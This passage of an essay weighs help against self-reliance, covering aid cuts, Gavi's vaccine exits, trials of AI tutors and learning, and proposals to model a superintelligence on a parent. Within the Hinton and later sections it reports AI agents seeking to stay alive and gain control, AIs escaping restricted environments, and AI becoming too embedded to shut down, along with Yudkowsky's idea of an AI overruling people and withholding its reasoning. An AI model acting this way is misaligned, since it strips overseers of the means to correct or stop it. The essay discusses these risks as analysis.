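The editors could still prove partly right. Tanzania did raise taxes, and African leaders have made many promises since. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, wants at least 20 countries to fund more than half of their own health budgets by 2030. But in January 2026 Angela Apeagyei, who tracks health spending at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, told Think Global Health that the response so far was "speeches and baby steps".

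### Gavi's rising payments

Gavi, an international alliance that helps poorer countries buy vaccines, has long planned for countries to stop needing its help. Under the rules it used up to 2025, the poorest countries paid 20 cents a dose. Once a country rose above the World Bank's low-income line, its share of the price went up by 15% a year. When its average income passed a higher threshold, it had eight years (five under an earlier version of the rule) to work up to paying the full price.

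Suppose a country needs vaccines worth $10 million a year and pays $2 million when it leaves the low-income group. After five annual increases of 15%, it pays 2 × 1.15⁵, or about $4 million. If it then crosses the second threshold, its payment rises by roughly $0.75 million a year for eight years. If Gavi had left without warning at the start, the country would have needed an extra $8 million immediately.

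By 2025, 19 countries had left Gavi's support in this way. Most kept their vaccination programmes going. Bhutan and Sri Lanka, which left at the end of 2015, have continued to give more than 90% of infants the three-dose vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. But in several of the years after Angola left, only about half of its infants got all three doses, although its coverage had been poor before. Vietnam ran short of vaccines in 2023 while changing how it bought them, so a country can have the money for vaccines and still lack a reliable way to buy them.

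These results don't prove that the gradual exit caused the success. Countries leave Gavi because they have become richer, and richer countries usually vaccinate more children anyway. Angola had become richer largely through oil, which raised its average income without giving it a good health service. Gavi has also made exceptions to its rule when income was a bad guide. It gave Nigeria until 2028 to take over because so many children there were still unvaccinated.

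### Notice, practice and money

The European cuts suggest that notice alone is not enough. Bedasso found that African governments reacted quickly when American money stopped in early 2025, but did little about the phased cuts that other donors announced later that year. Those cuts may not have reached them yet, and governments may also put off dealing with a loss that is still two budgets away. A later summary, *How African governments responded to the 2025 Aid shock* (Bedasso, 2026), recommends that donors and governments agree on dates, responsibilities and sources of money before funding changes. Gavi's rule goes further by requiring a country to start paying years before the support ends, so that its finance ministry gets practice at budgeting for vaccines while mistakes still do little harm.

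The United States has since moved towards something similar. By mid-January 2026 it had signed agreements with 15 African governments, which must raise their own health spending over five years to get American money. An analysis by the campaign group Public Citizen found that American health funding for 18 countries will fall by 59% from its level before 2025 (Cullinan, 2026, *By 2030, US To Cut Health Funding To 18 Countries By 59%*).

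These agreements give governments the notice they lacked in 2025, and a reason to budget for health. But they follow fixed dates, whereas the payments Gavi requires from a country rise as it gets richer. The United States also asks for other things in return, such as rapid access to information about new diseases. American officials delayed agreements with Zambia and the Democratic Republic of Congo while seeking better access to their minerals. Ellerman would expect a government that signs on such terms to do what the donor checks and not much more.

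More time is of limited use to a government that can't afford to take over. In 2023 American health aid to Malawi, Somalia and South Sudan was larger than what each government spent on health itself, so each would have to more than double its health budget to replace it. South Africa could keep most HIV treatment going after American aid stopped abruptly because it had a large budget and a working health service, and the aid had paid for specific programmes that the government could absorb. A slower exit would probably have saved lives in all four countries. But in the three poorer ones, a fixed end date could still come before the government can pay, however carefully it prepares.

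## AI that gives students answers or hints

The aid cuts of 2025 were an unplanned test of which governments could manage without American money. Researchers who study AI assistants run a similar test on purpose. They let some people use an AI for a while, take it away, and compare how well they manage alone with how well people who never had it do. Chatbots are the nearest thing so far to a machine that can solve most of the problems people bring to it, and they are easier to study than parents or donors because researchers can control the kind of help a chatbot gives.

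### A chatbot in Turkish maths lessons

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

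The researchers varied only the help each class got during practice. Some classes had a plain chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and usually gave students the answer if they asked. Others had a tutor that ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Its instructions also included the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The remaining classes had only their textbooks and notes. The table uses figures from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, converted to marks out of 100.

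| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hint tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with the plain chatbot did 48% better than the no-AI group in practice but 17% worse in the exam. The hint tutor more than doubled practice marks but left exam marks almost unchanged.

Students who used the plain chatbot probably copied its answers and so missed the practice. It might also have taught them wrong methods, since it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?", the students' most common message. But if students had learned its methods, its errors of reasoning on a practice problem should have lowered their marks on the matching exam problem, and they did not noticeably do so. The students also lost about as many practice marks to its arithmetic slips as to its errors of reasoning,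 although anyone following the working could have caught many of those slips.

Unlike the plain chatbot, the hint tutor withheld solutions and had the correct ones to work from. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of these two differences, though the evidence of copying suggests that withholding solutions mattered more. In the replication of Wood's experiment, by contrast, three-year-olds who watched demonstrations did as well as those who got carefully adjusted help. A child who watches a tutor join two blocks sees how to do it, whereas a student can copy an answer without reading the steps.

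Students misjudged how the tools affected their learning. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the hint tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. A company that relied on either group's answers to judge whether its tutor helped them learn would have been misled.

### Programmers learning a new library

Adults also have to learn new skills at work, often under pressure to finish quickly. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without using AI.

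The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
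|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Half of these programmers used the AI in ways associated with scores below 40%. Most of the others did about as well as people without AI. Each row covers only two to seven people, so the exact scores mean little. The programmers also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

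Making mistakes seems to have helped people learn. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical AI user, and the largest gap in quiz scores was on questions about finding errors in code. This fits Lizzeri and Siniscalchi's model, in which a child whose parent softens every mistake gets less evidence about what to do differently. Effort alone was not enough, since AI users who typed out the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it but got similar quiz scores.

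### Giving up sooner

Leonard's preschoolers gave up sooner on a box after an adult had finished their puzzle. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in three randomized experiments with 1,222 American adults. Some could ask GPT-5 for help with fractions or reading questions. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. There was no penalty for wrong answers, so people who skipped a problem were choosing not to try.

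| Experiment | Solved after AI help | Solved without earlier AI help | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without earlier AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerated the gap because the researchers left out people who solved fewer than three of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could reach three by asking it for answers. The second experiment instead screened people with a test that everyone took without AI. The difference in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

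In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group reported using it mainly to get answers. These people later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the group without AI. All three groups had done about equally well at the start. However, nobody's pay depended on their score, and the people who asked for answers may have cared less.

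Children may take an adult's help as a sign that they are incapable, but that explanation seems less likely here, because a chatbot answers everyone and so its help implies no judgment of the person asking. Liu and colleagues suggest that people get used to answers arriving in seconds, so working alone starts to feel slow. Some participants may also have been annoyed at losing the AI. Everyone took the test immediately, so the results don't show whether the effect lasted even an hour.

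In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 participants earned a point for each logic puzzle they solved, and some could give up part of a point to see where one object belonged. People asked for this help about twice as often when the deduction was smaller. When everyone later worked alone, the group without help had improved most and the group with the smaller deduction least. This order fits Ellerman's view that the doer should have a stake, but the differences were weak. How long people reasoned before asking predicted their improvement, while the number of times they asked did not.

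### When people learned more with AI

Other trials have found that students learn more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. When tested without AI, those who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later.

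These students had an ordinary chatbot, like the Turkish students who did worse. But more than half of those allowed to use AI had it explain concepts, and nearly all the students, with or without AI, used most of the 35 minutes. The few who only had it do the work for them wrote better essays at first, but their advantage had disappeared a week later. At home, students can stop as soon as they have an answer. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform and concluded that AI had reduced both study time and learning. The study was observational, so other changes in those years could explain part of the result.

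Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments in which learners used the same AI but some were randomly steered away from having it do the work, for example by making it withhold answers. This raised later test scores in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison of people who chose hints with people who chose answers. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found that AI help during maths practice was most useful just after a mistake, though the evidence of gains on a later test was weak.

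AI tutors can also do as well as human tutors in a single session. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared them on questions like those in the GRE, an American exam for graduate school admission. After an hour with an AI tutor, students improved by about six percentage points more than students who had watched unrelated videos. Students with human tutors improved by about the same amount. The students took the test straight afterwards, and an hour alone with a textbook might have helped too.

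The largest trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), measured learning among 7,200 students over whole terms. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and the trial randomly assigned each class to get the tools immediately or a term later. Many instructors built coaches that answered questions with further questions, or simulated clients for students to interview. Most required students to attempt a problem before seeing the answer.

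On exams that students took without AI, the tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile. The uncertainty range is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59. The trial couldn't show which tools worked, and designing a tool may have led instructors to rethink the rest of their teaching. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that AI help in general weakens students.

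### When a lost skill matters

Losing a skill may not matter much if the tool will still be there. The Turkish results allow a rough calculation. The plain chatbot added 13.7 marks while students had it and cost them 5.4 once it was gone. If a student can use it on a share *a* of later problems, the student comes out ahead when

13.7 × a > 5.4 × (1 − a),

which means when *a* is more than about 0.28. Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time would have raised the total marks of someone who could use it on a third of later problems. Current models make far fewer mistakes on school maths, so the gain from having one would be larger. However, the calculation assumes that the loss stays the same size after years of use, and nobody has measured that. According to the review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), most of the evidence covers minutes to weeks.

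Some skills also matter because others depend on them. Liu and colleagues point out that a student who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra. An adult who already knows algebra loses much less by letting a machine do the fractions.

A person may also need the skill to check the machine's work. Someone who follows a navigation app to a friend's house can tell whether it worked without being able to read a map. A programmer who can't find errors in code can't check an AI's code as easily. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who used AI fell furthest behind those who didn't at finding errors.

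Medicine has the best-known example. After some clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, experienced doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before the introduction. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains why critics doubt that the doctors lost skill. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, the study covered only 19 doctors, and their detection of advanced growths did not clearly fall.

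We know less about whether people can still check an AI's claims after relying on it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people were more accurate with AI help. But over several weeks, they became less accurate on new items given just after they had used the AI. The study had no comparison group without AI, so the AI may not have caused the decline.

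### Assistance by empowerment

The hint tutor worked because teachers had decided in advance what the students should learn. A general assistant often has no information about what a person wants, and if it infers the wrong goal, it may steer them toward something they don't want. *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020) proposes an assistant that tries to increase the person's ability to affect what happens next, so that they can pursue whatever goal they have without the assistant needing to infer it. This resembles Ellerman's advice to supply the means and let the doer decide how to use them.

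Empowerment is the most influence that a person's actions could have over the future from where they are now. As a formula, it is

E = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

A is the person's action and S′ is the situation that follows. H(S′) measures how uncertain that situation is, in bits, and H(S′ | A) measures how uncertain it remains once we know the action. The difference, called mutual information, measures how much the action determines the situation. "Max" means we assume the person chooses among actions in whatever way makes this difference largest, so empowerment depends on what they could do rather than what they usually do. If each action always leads to the same situation, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the person can reach.

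Suppose a woman in a wheelchair is in a hall with three doors and can open only one. She can reach two places, the hall and one room, so her empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If a helper props open the other two doors, she can reach four places and her empowerment rises to 2 bits. A helper that guessed she was hungry might instead push her into the kitchen when she wanted to go to the garden.

Her empowerment depends on how much her actions affect the outcome, as well as on how many outcomes are possible. If her chair ignored the controls and took her to one of the four places at random, H(S′) would still be 2 bits. But knowing her action wouldn't help us predict where she ended up, so H(S′ | A) would also be 2 bits and her empowerment would be zero.

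The researchers tried the method with real people, who steered a simulated lunar lander while the AI shared the controls. They acknowledge that it can't do better than a helper that knows the person's goal. The method is most useful when the goal is hard to infer.

Empowerment also gives a cupboard she will never enter as much weight as the bathroom. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) points out that the earlier approach may not help people reach their actual goals and is hard to use in complicated settings. Its method learns which outcomes a person's current actions seem to be leading towards, and increases the person's influence over them. This avoids spending effort on useless options, but the helper still has to infer something about what the person wants.

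Helping one person can reduce another's influence. For example, a helper might clear one person's doorway by stacking the boxes in front of a neighbour's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that assistants helping one user can disempower a bystander. It measures the harm by how much the assistant reduces the effect of the bystander's actions on the future.

Empowerment does not necessarily protect self-reliance either. If the helper stays and opens any door on request, the woman has 2 bits of empowerment, although she can still open only one door herself. The plain chatbot gave the Turkish students this kind of influence, and they lost it when the exam began. To protect self-reliance, a designer could measure the empowerment a person would have after the helper left. The helper would then have a reason to fit easier door handles or teach the woman to manage the existing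 ones. But to choose between these, it would need to predict how much she would learn from practice, and the formula does not provide that prediction.

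## Proposals to model a superintelligence on a parent

The builders of a superintelligence would have to decide how much of people's work it should do. Several writers have used parents as a model, but they disagree about which part of parenting to copy. Some want the AI to help people become independent, as parents do with a growing child, while the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton wants it to protect people as a mother protects a baby.

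### What people would want if they knew more

An early and detailed proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The paper tries to describe what a superintelligence should aim for if anyone worked out how to give it an aim. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A does what he asked without helping him. Fred's "volition", as Yudkowsky uses the word, is what he would choose if he knew the facts, and Yudkowsky thinks a helpful AI should act on that.

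The proposal extends this to everyone alive. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would act where these wishes agreed and leave options open where they didn't. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary of the proposal, recommends this goal only to developers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals.

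Under this definition, the AI works out what people would think after decades of growing up, without anyone having to go through those decades. The definition therefore doesn't require the AI to hold back. If wiser people would want it to solve every problem, it would do so.

Yudkowsky guessed that people would want much less. He expected the AI to give civilisation "emergency first aid" but leave people to do humanity's work and decide its future. It might change a few background conditions of life, such as ageing, but people could learn the new rules and plan their own days around them. He didn't want programmers to build these limits in, because they were only his guesses about what people would want.

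Yudkowsky compared humanity to a child when he described how the arrangement might end. The AI would give people "a breathing space to grow up". At first it could overrule a decision that they would later look back on with horror. As they became wiser, their decisions would come closer to their volitions, until they could decide by direct vote. He thought that in the meantime the AI should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies. This would give people less guidance than Wood's tutors gave, since the tutors offered hints.

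A reader, Samantha Atkins, objected that this would still be a solution from outside humanity, whether or not anyone called the AI a parent, and asked why people shouldn't improve themselves instead. Yudkowsky replied that humans would have built the AI and intended its effects, so humanity would, in an abstract way, have solved its own problems. This reply is weak because the same reasoning would make a country self-reliant even if foreigners ran all its clinics, since the foreigners are human too.

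Yudkowsky was also wary of people who act like parents towards other adults. He thought people should accept a friend's disagreement once the friend has heard their argument, because people predict each other badly and have an evolved urge to interfere. He described the relationship between parents and children as a dangerous exception that society accepts. He thought different precautions would apply to an AI.

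### Help that makes effort pointless

In his 2009 essay *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky describes two ways that strong help could harm people. The help could determine the outcome regardless of what they did, or they could rely so much on being rescued that they stopped trying. He observes that some children with huge trust funds never become strong, though others do. He offers no data for this, and the links researchers have found between overparenting and young people's problems are mostly modest.

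He illustrates the first problem with an AI that wants someone to end up with at least $1,000,000 and can predict what she will earn. It predicts $999,750, so it gives her $250. This looks like almost no help. But if it had predicted that she would earn nothing, it would have given her the whole million. Whatever amount x she earns, up to a million, her total is

x + (1,000,000 − x) = 1,000,000.

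Now suppose the AI gives her a fixed $1,000,000 instead, regardless of what she will earn. Her total becomes 1,000,000 + x.

| She earns | Total with a top-up | Total with a fixed gift |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

With the top-up, her work makes no difference to how much she ends up with, while with the fixed gift she has more for every dollar she earns. Yudkowsky concludes that the AI that gives her a million dollars interferes less with her life than the one that gives her $250. If he is right, the amount of help is a poor measure of how much control it takes away from the recipient.

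The essay raises a difficulty with this conclusion, which is that the woman seems to care how the AI reached its decision, even if it gives her the same money either way. One commenter suggested a simpler test, asking what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less. This framing is better because it concerns the AI's policy rather than the details of its thinking.

A fixed gift can still lead to the second problem, since someone with a million dollars may not feel like working. The AI could pretend no help was coming and then help anyway. Yudkowsky rejects this because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

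He himself suggests giving people a world with better rules and then leaving them to use it. Engineers can design aeroplanes because gravity is predictable and works the same way for everyone. He thinks people would start praying to an AI that adjusted events to suit each of them. One commenter doubted that the better rules could be so simple. For example, a rule that prevented serious injuries would have to distinguish an injury from an operation, which might take something intelligent.

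Yudkowsky does not want people to do everything themselves. He writes that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI found the cure. This resembles Ellerman's exception for vaccination. The argument for withholding help applies to things people value doing themselves, and people may disagree about what those are. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky says his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf, but someone with different memories might want more help.

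### Raising people to independence

In online discussions of AI safety, some people have proposed parental guidance as a model for a superintelligence. In one version, a child plays in a sandpit while an adult watches for broken glass. The adult doesn't direct the game, and lets the child make small mistakes. Similarly, an AI would protect people from catastrophe but let them try things that might fail. It would give them more control as they became wiser, and would stay if they never became wise enough.

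Others reverse the roles and cast humans as the parents. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, suggests that humans might learn from parenting how to raise AIs that share their values but can also form their own. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, propose that humans gradually reduce their control over a developing AI, as autonomy-supportive parents would. But Gopnik also describes what supporters of parental guidance want an AI to do, which is to turn people who can't make their own decisions into people who can.

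A parent who lets a four-year-old struggle with a zip can be confident that the child will manage it in a year or two. The most serious objection to modelling a superintelligence on a parent is that nobody has similar evidence that adults will become wise enough to run a world with superintelligence in it. People have called for more wisdom for thousands of years, and critics see little sign of it. Defenders reply that violence has declined and that people have had little incentive to become wiser. These are reasons for hope, but they don't make human progress as predictable as a child's development.

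Critics also doubt that the AI could ever give up all control over people. Laws still restrain adults, and an AI that cared about people would not let someone destroy the world because that person had grown up. Supporters answer that a grown-up person wouldn't want to. But someone must still judge who has grown up, and in this proposal that could be the AI.

The sandpit analogy also leaves out competitors. While the child plays, others may be building factories and armies, and the child will inherit nothing unless the parent competes with them. A protective AI might therefore have to gain a lot of power before it could hand any over. It would also have to decide who should receive that power, because it would be looking after billions of people who want different things.

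### Hinton's maternal instincts

Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, is more concerned with whether people survive than with whether they become independent. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that people should stop trying to dominate AI and instead give it "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025). Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes him explaining that he expects any smart AI agent to try to stay alive and get more control. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said.

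He also argued that the instinct would last. An AI able to rewrite itself could remove its concern for people, but most AI mothers would not want to, because they would not want people to die. This is a reason to expect an AI that cares about people to keep caring, but it doesn't explain how to make an AI care in the first place. According to Entrepreneur, Hinton said he didn't know how to do that.

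Geoffrey Hinton proposes modeling a superintelligence on a mother. In late 2025 he told Zhao (2025) that he had held this view for only a few months. He explained that babies survive because evolution made their mothers unable to tolerate the sound of crying. He has repeated the idea since, and TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as wanting "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because people can fire an assistant but not their mother.

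On withholding help, Hinton's model is almost the opposite of parental guidance. A mother who can't bear to hear crying will step in quickly, like the donor in Buchanan's dilemma who can't bear to refuse. A baby needs this, but it could prevent an older child from learning to manage alone. Hinton's plan also doesn't require the baby to grow up. Some online critics object that this would leave humanity in permanent infancy. They add that real mothers get exhausted, and that their care can turn into control if it continues after their children have grown up.

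Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. The Decoder reports that he called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own approach, in which engineers build an AI that can act only to achieve set goals within strict guardrails. His guardrails include empathy and subservience to humans, and simple rules such as not running people over. Subservience would give people more control than a baby has over a parent, but it wouldn't protect their self-reliance, because a subservient AI would do their work whenever they asked.

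The Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li rejects the view that AI is separate from human purposes. Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that she called AI a tool when she appeared with Hinton at the same conference a year later. She complained that telling students "AI can do this. Just use it" leaves out their own agency. She was talking about education, not maternal instincts, but if AI remains a tool, people can decide when to stop using it. Hinton pointed to AIs that had recently escaped the restricted environments where companies were running them, which is hard to reconcile with calling them only tools.

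### Care that refuses a request

Parents also refuse some of their children's requests. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, points out that this is difficult to reproduce in a machine. An assistant that infers people's goals might see a man reaching for a cup and hand it to him. But a caregiver often has to refuse a child's request or physically stop the child. Christian asks what goal a machine would have to pursue to do this.

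Comparing a superintelligence to a parent can blur two reasons for refusing a child. A father may take scissors away from his son to keep him safe, or decline to tie the boy's shoelaces so that he learns to do it himself. Hinton's protective mother has an obvious reason to take away the scissors, but she has a reason to leave the shoelaces to the child only if she also cares about his later abilities.

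Christian also discusses E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which a Machine feeds, houses and treats everyone. Babies who seem likely to become too strong are killed, because athletes would be unhappy in a world with no rivers to swim in or trees to climb. Christian concludes that carers must accept people as they are. The story is fiction and so isn't evidence about real AI, but it shows that people's satisfaction is a poor test of good care, since people in the story are content partly because those who would want something else are killed.

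### The argument in six premises

None of these writers sets out the whole case for holding back, but their reasons fit together as follows.

| | Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A superintelligence could solve most of the problems people face. | Factual |
| 2 | If it routinely did so, people would become less able or less willing to manage for themselves. | Factual |
| 3 | If it protected them from disaster and left them suitable problems, they would become more capable. | Factual |
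| 4 | It could tell which problems to leave and when to step in. | Factual |
| 5 | It is good for people to run their own lives, even where the AI would do it better. | Value |
| 6 | What people gain from the problems left to them outweighs the harm those problems do. | Both |

The argument is that a superintelligence, like a parent, should leave people some problems to solve and give them less guidance as they become more capable. This assumes that someone can build an AI that cares about people, which Yudkowsky and Hinton both regard as an unsolved problem.

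Someone could want the AI to hold back without accepting premises 2 and 3. The woman who receives the $250 top-up hasn't lost any skill, but her work no longer affects the outcome. If that alone is bad, evidence that help leaves people's abilities intact would not answer Yudkowsky's concern. Supporters of parental guidance depend much more on premise 3, because they want people to take over eventually. Hinton's proposal needs neither premise, because the AI mother he describes never leaves.

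In premise 6, avoidable suffering counts against holding back. If an AI that could cure a disease today leaves it to human scientists, the scientists may become more skilled, but the patients who die in the meantime gain nothing. *The Solved World*, an essay that defends leaving people some uncertainty in their lives, denies that this means wanting people to suffer. It argues only that, beyond some point, an AI that optimises people's lives stops them from shaping those lives themselves, and it admits that nobody can specify that point in advance.

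Yudkowsky's emergency first aid would make premise 6 easier to accept by removing the worst harms. But the superintelligence would still have to distinguish emergencies from problems that people should solve themselves. A famine is clearly an emergency, but chronic pain, loneliness and a failing business are harder to classify. Someone with one of these problems may well judge it differently from someone who thinks people should learn to cope.

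## Where the comparison with a superintelligence holds and where it fails

Malaria is a useful test of the argument for holding back because it kills many people, yet people have slowly been learning to control it themselves. Suppose a superintelligence discovers a cheap pill that clears the infection and prevents another for years. It could make the pills and deliver them to every clinic, teach people how the pill works and how to make it, or withhold it and leave scientists to find a cure. It could also deliver pills now and train people to take over production later.

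A superintelligence would face choices similar to those of parents and donors, but it may differ from them in six relevant ways: whether people could ever do without it, whether it will stay, how much it knows, whether it can make binding commitments, how it affects governments, and what right it has to decide. Nobody has seen a superintelligence help people or refuse to, so claims about what would happen rest on argument and on evidence from parents, donors and current AI.

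### Whether people could ever manage alone

Children grow up, and countries such as Sri Lanka have stopped needing Gavi's help with vaccines. A parent or donor who holds back can therefore expect the child or country to manage alone eventually. But people may never catch up with a superintelligence. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer compares the gap to the one between humans and ants. He imagines humans who exist to serve ants and have to deal with a fungus that is killing the colonies. Humans who may only give information can't help, because ants can't understand infectious disease. If they may only do things that ants would recognise, they can steer infected ants away from the nest but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

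Conitzer wants to show how hard it would be to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, but his story also counts against withholding help. An ant that struggles with a fungus for years doesn't learn medicine. If the problems a superintelligence leaves to people are as far beyond them, people will suffer from these problems without learning to solve them.

He considers the reply that human understanding can keep growing through language, culture and help from AI. He accepts that people have a lot left to learn, but doubts that everything important is within their reach. His example is quantum physics, which people still find unintuitive after a century. This is weak evidence of a limit, since engineers use the theory successfully without that intuition.

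A better defence of the comparison is that people can be self-reliant without matching their helper, as long as they can meet the demands of their own lives. A woman who leaves home needs to be able to feed herself, even if her father cooks better. Countries that no longer receive Gavi's vaccine aid are still poorer than its donors. But the demands might rise. If AIs run most companies and armies, managing alone could take abilities that nobody has.

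People seem able to eliminate malaria without a superintelligence's help. The World Health Organization certified Sri Lanka free of the disease in 2016 and China in 2021. If a superintelligence invented a new pill, people might not understand how it works, but they could still learn to make and use it, as doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone could explain its effects.

A superintelligence might also raise people's abilities directly, perhaps with drugs or brain implants, a possibility Conitzer sets aside. This would let people catch up, but it would also remove much of the superintelligence's reason to hold back help. If a treatment could turn someone into a capable scientist, she wouldn't need years of unsolved problems to become one. The treatment would resemble Ellerman's example of vaccination. Leaving problems for her to solve would then make sense only if she valued the effort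 itself or didn't want the treatment.

### Losing the helper

Parents die and donor countries elect new governments, so self-reliance is partly a protection against losing the helper. The aid cuts of 2025 are evidence that this loss can harm people who are unprepared for it. A superintelligence, however, might never leave. If people could be sure that it would stay and remain benevolent, they would no longer need that protection, and the only reason left to keep a skill would be that they value having it.

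Nobody could be completely sure of keeping the AI, and even a small chance of losing it can justify some preparation. Suppose that malaria would return to about 600,000 deaths a year, close to the World Health Organization's recent estimates, if the AI stopped supplying the pill, and that people would need five years to restart production without trained staff but only one year with them. If the AI was lost, having the staff would prevent four years of deaths, or 2.4 million. Keeping the staff trained would therefore save an average of 24,000 lives a year if the chance of losing the AI in any year is 1 in 100, and 240 if it is 1 in 10,000.

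These invented figures support training people, but not withholding the pill. They also show a difference from parenting. A child has to learn to dress himself because he can't rely on anyone else to do it once his parents are gone, but a society can rely on specialists, as it does for putting out fires. A few thousand people who know how to make the pill could protect everyone else if they practise often enough to keep the skill.

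The AI might also fail or turn against people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people may have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but find that stopping it would do too much harm, because hospitals or power grids depend on it. The paper recommends maintaining independent backup systems, keeping people with the relevant expertise, and rehearsing the switch to those backups. If doctors can still treat malaria themselves, for example, their patients will not lose care when the AI is shut down.

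This protection is most useful when an AI breaks down, or starts to misbehave while people can still stop it. It would help much less against a hostile superintelligence, which could close the clinics as easily as it could stop supplying them. To guard against that, people would need to keep control of the AI or not build it, even if they had practiced making pills themselves.

The order in which people get help and practice could matter too. *Exploratory Responsiveness and Adaptive Rigidity under AI-Assisted Optimization* (2026) compares two schedules with the same total amount of help, which comes either in the first half of a learning period or in the second. In its mathematical model, people who work alone build up a range of approaches at a rate ρ. Help narrows the way they work, though less so if they already have a wide range, and the narrowing fades at a rate δ. If each half lasts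 for a time L, the narrowing that remains at the end compares as follows:

narrowing with help first / narrowing with help last = e^((ρ − δ)L).

For example, if ρ is 0.5 a year, δ is 0.1 a year and each half lasts two years, people who got help first end up with about 2.2 times (e^0.8) as much narrowing as those who got it second. If the narrowing fades faster than people build their range, those who got help second end up with more, because their narrowing has had less time to fade.

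The result follows from the model's assumptions and is not a finding about real people. If the assumptions are roughly right, though, people who grow up with a superintelligence have more to lose than adults who learned to work before it existed. Schools could respond by having students work without AI first. A medical student might spend a year diagnosing simulated patients before using AI, so no real patient would have to wait for a cure.

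### Knowing whether people will succeed

Helpers often make mistakes because they know too little. Leonard and Shachnai report that parents underestimated their preschoolers' abilities on 43% of tasks. Donors have funded projects that local people could have told them would fail. A superintelligence might know each village as well as its residents do, and might distinguish a child who is stuck from one who is thinking. The harm aid has done through ignorance is therefore a poor guide to the harm a superintelligence would do.

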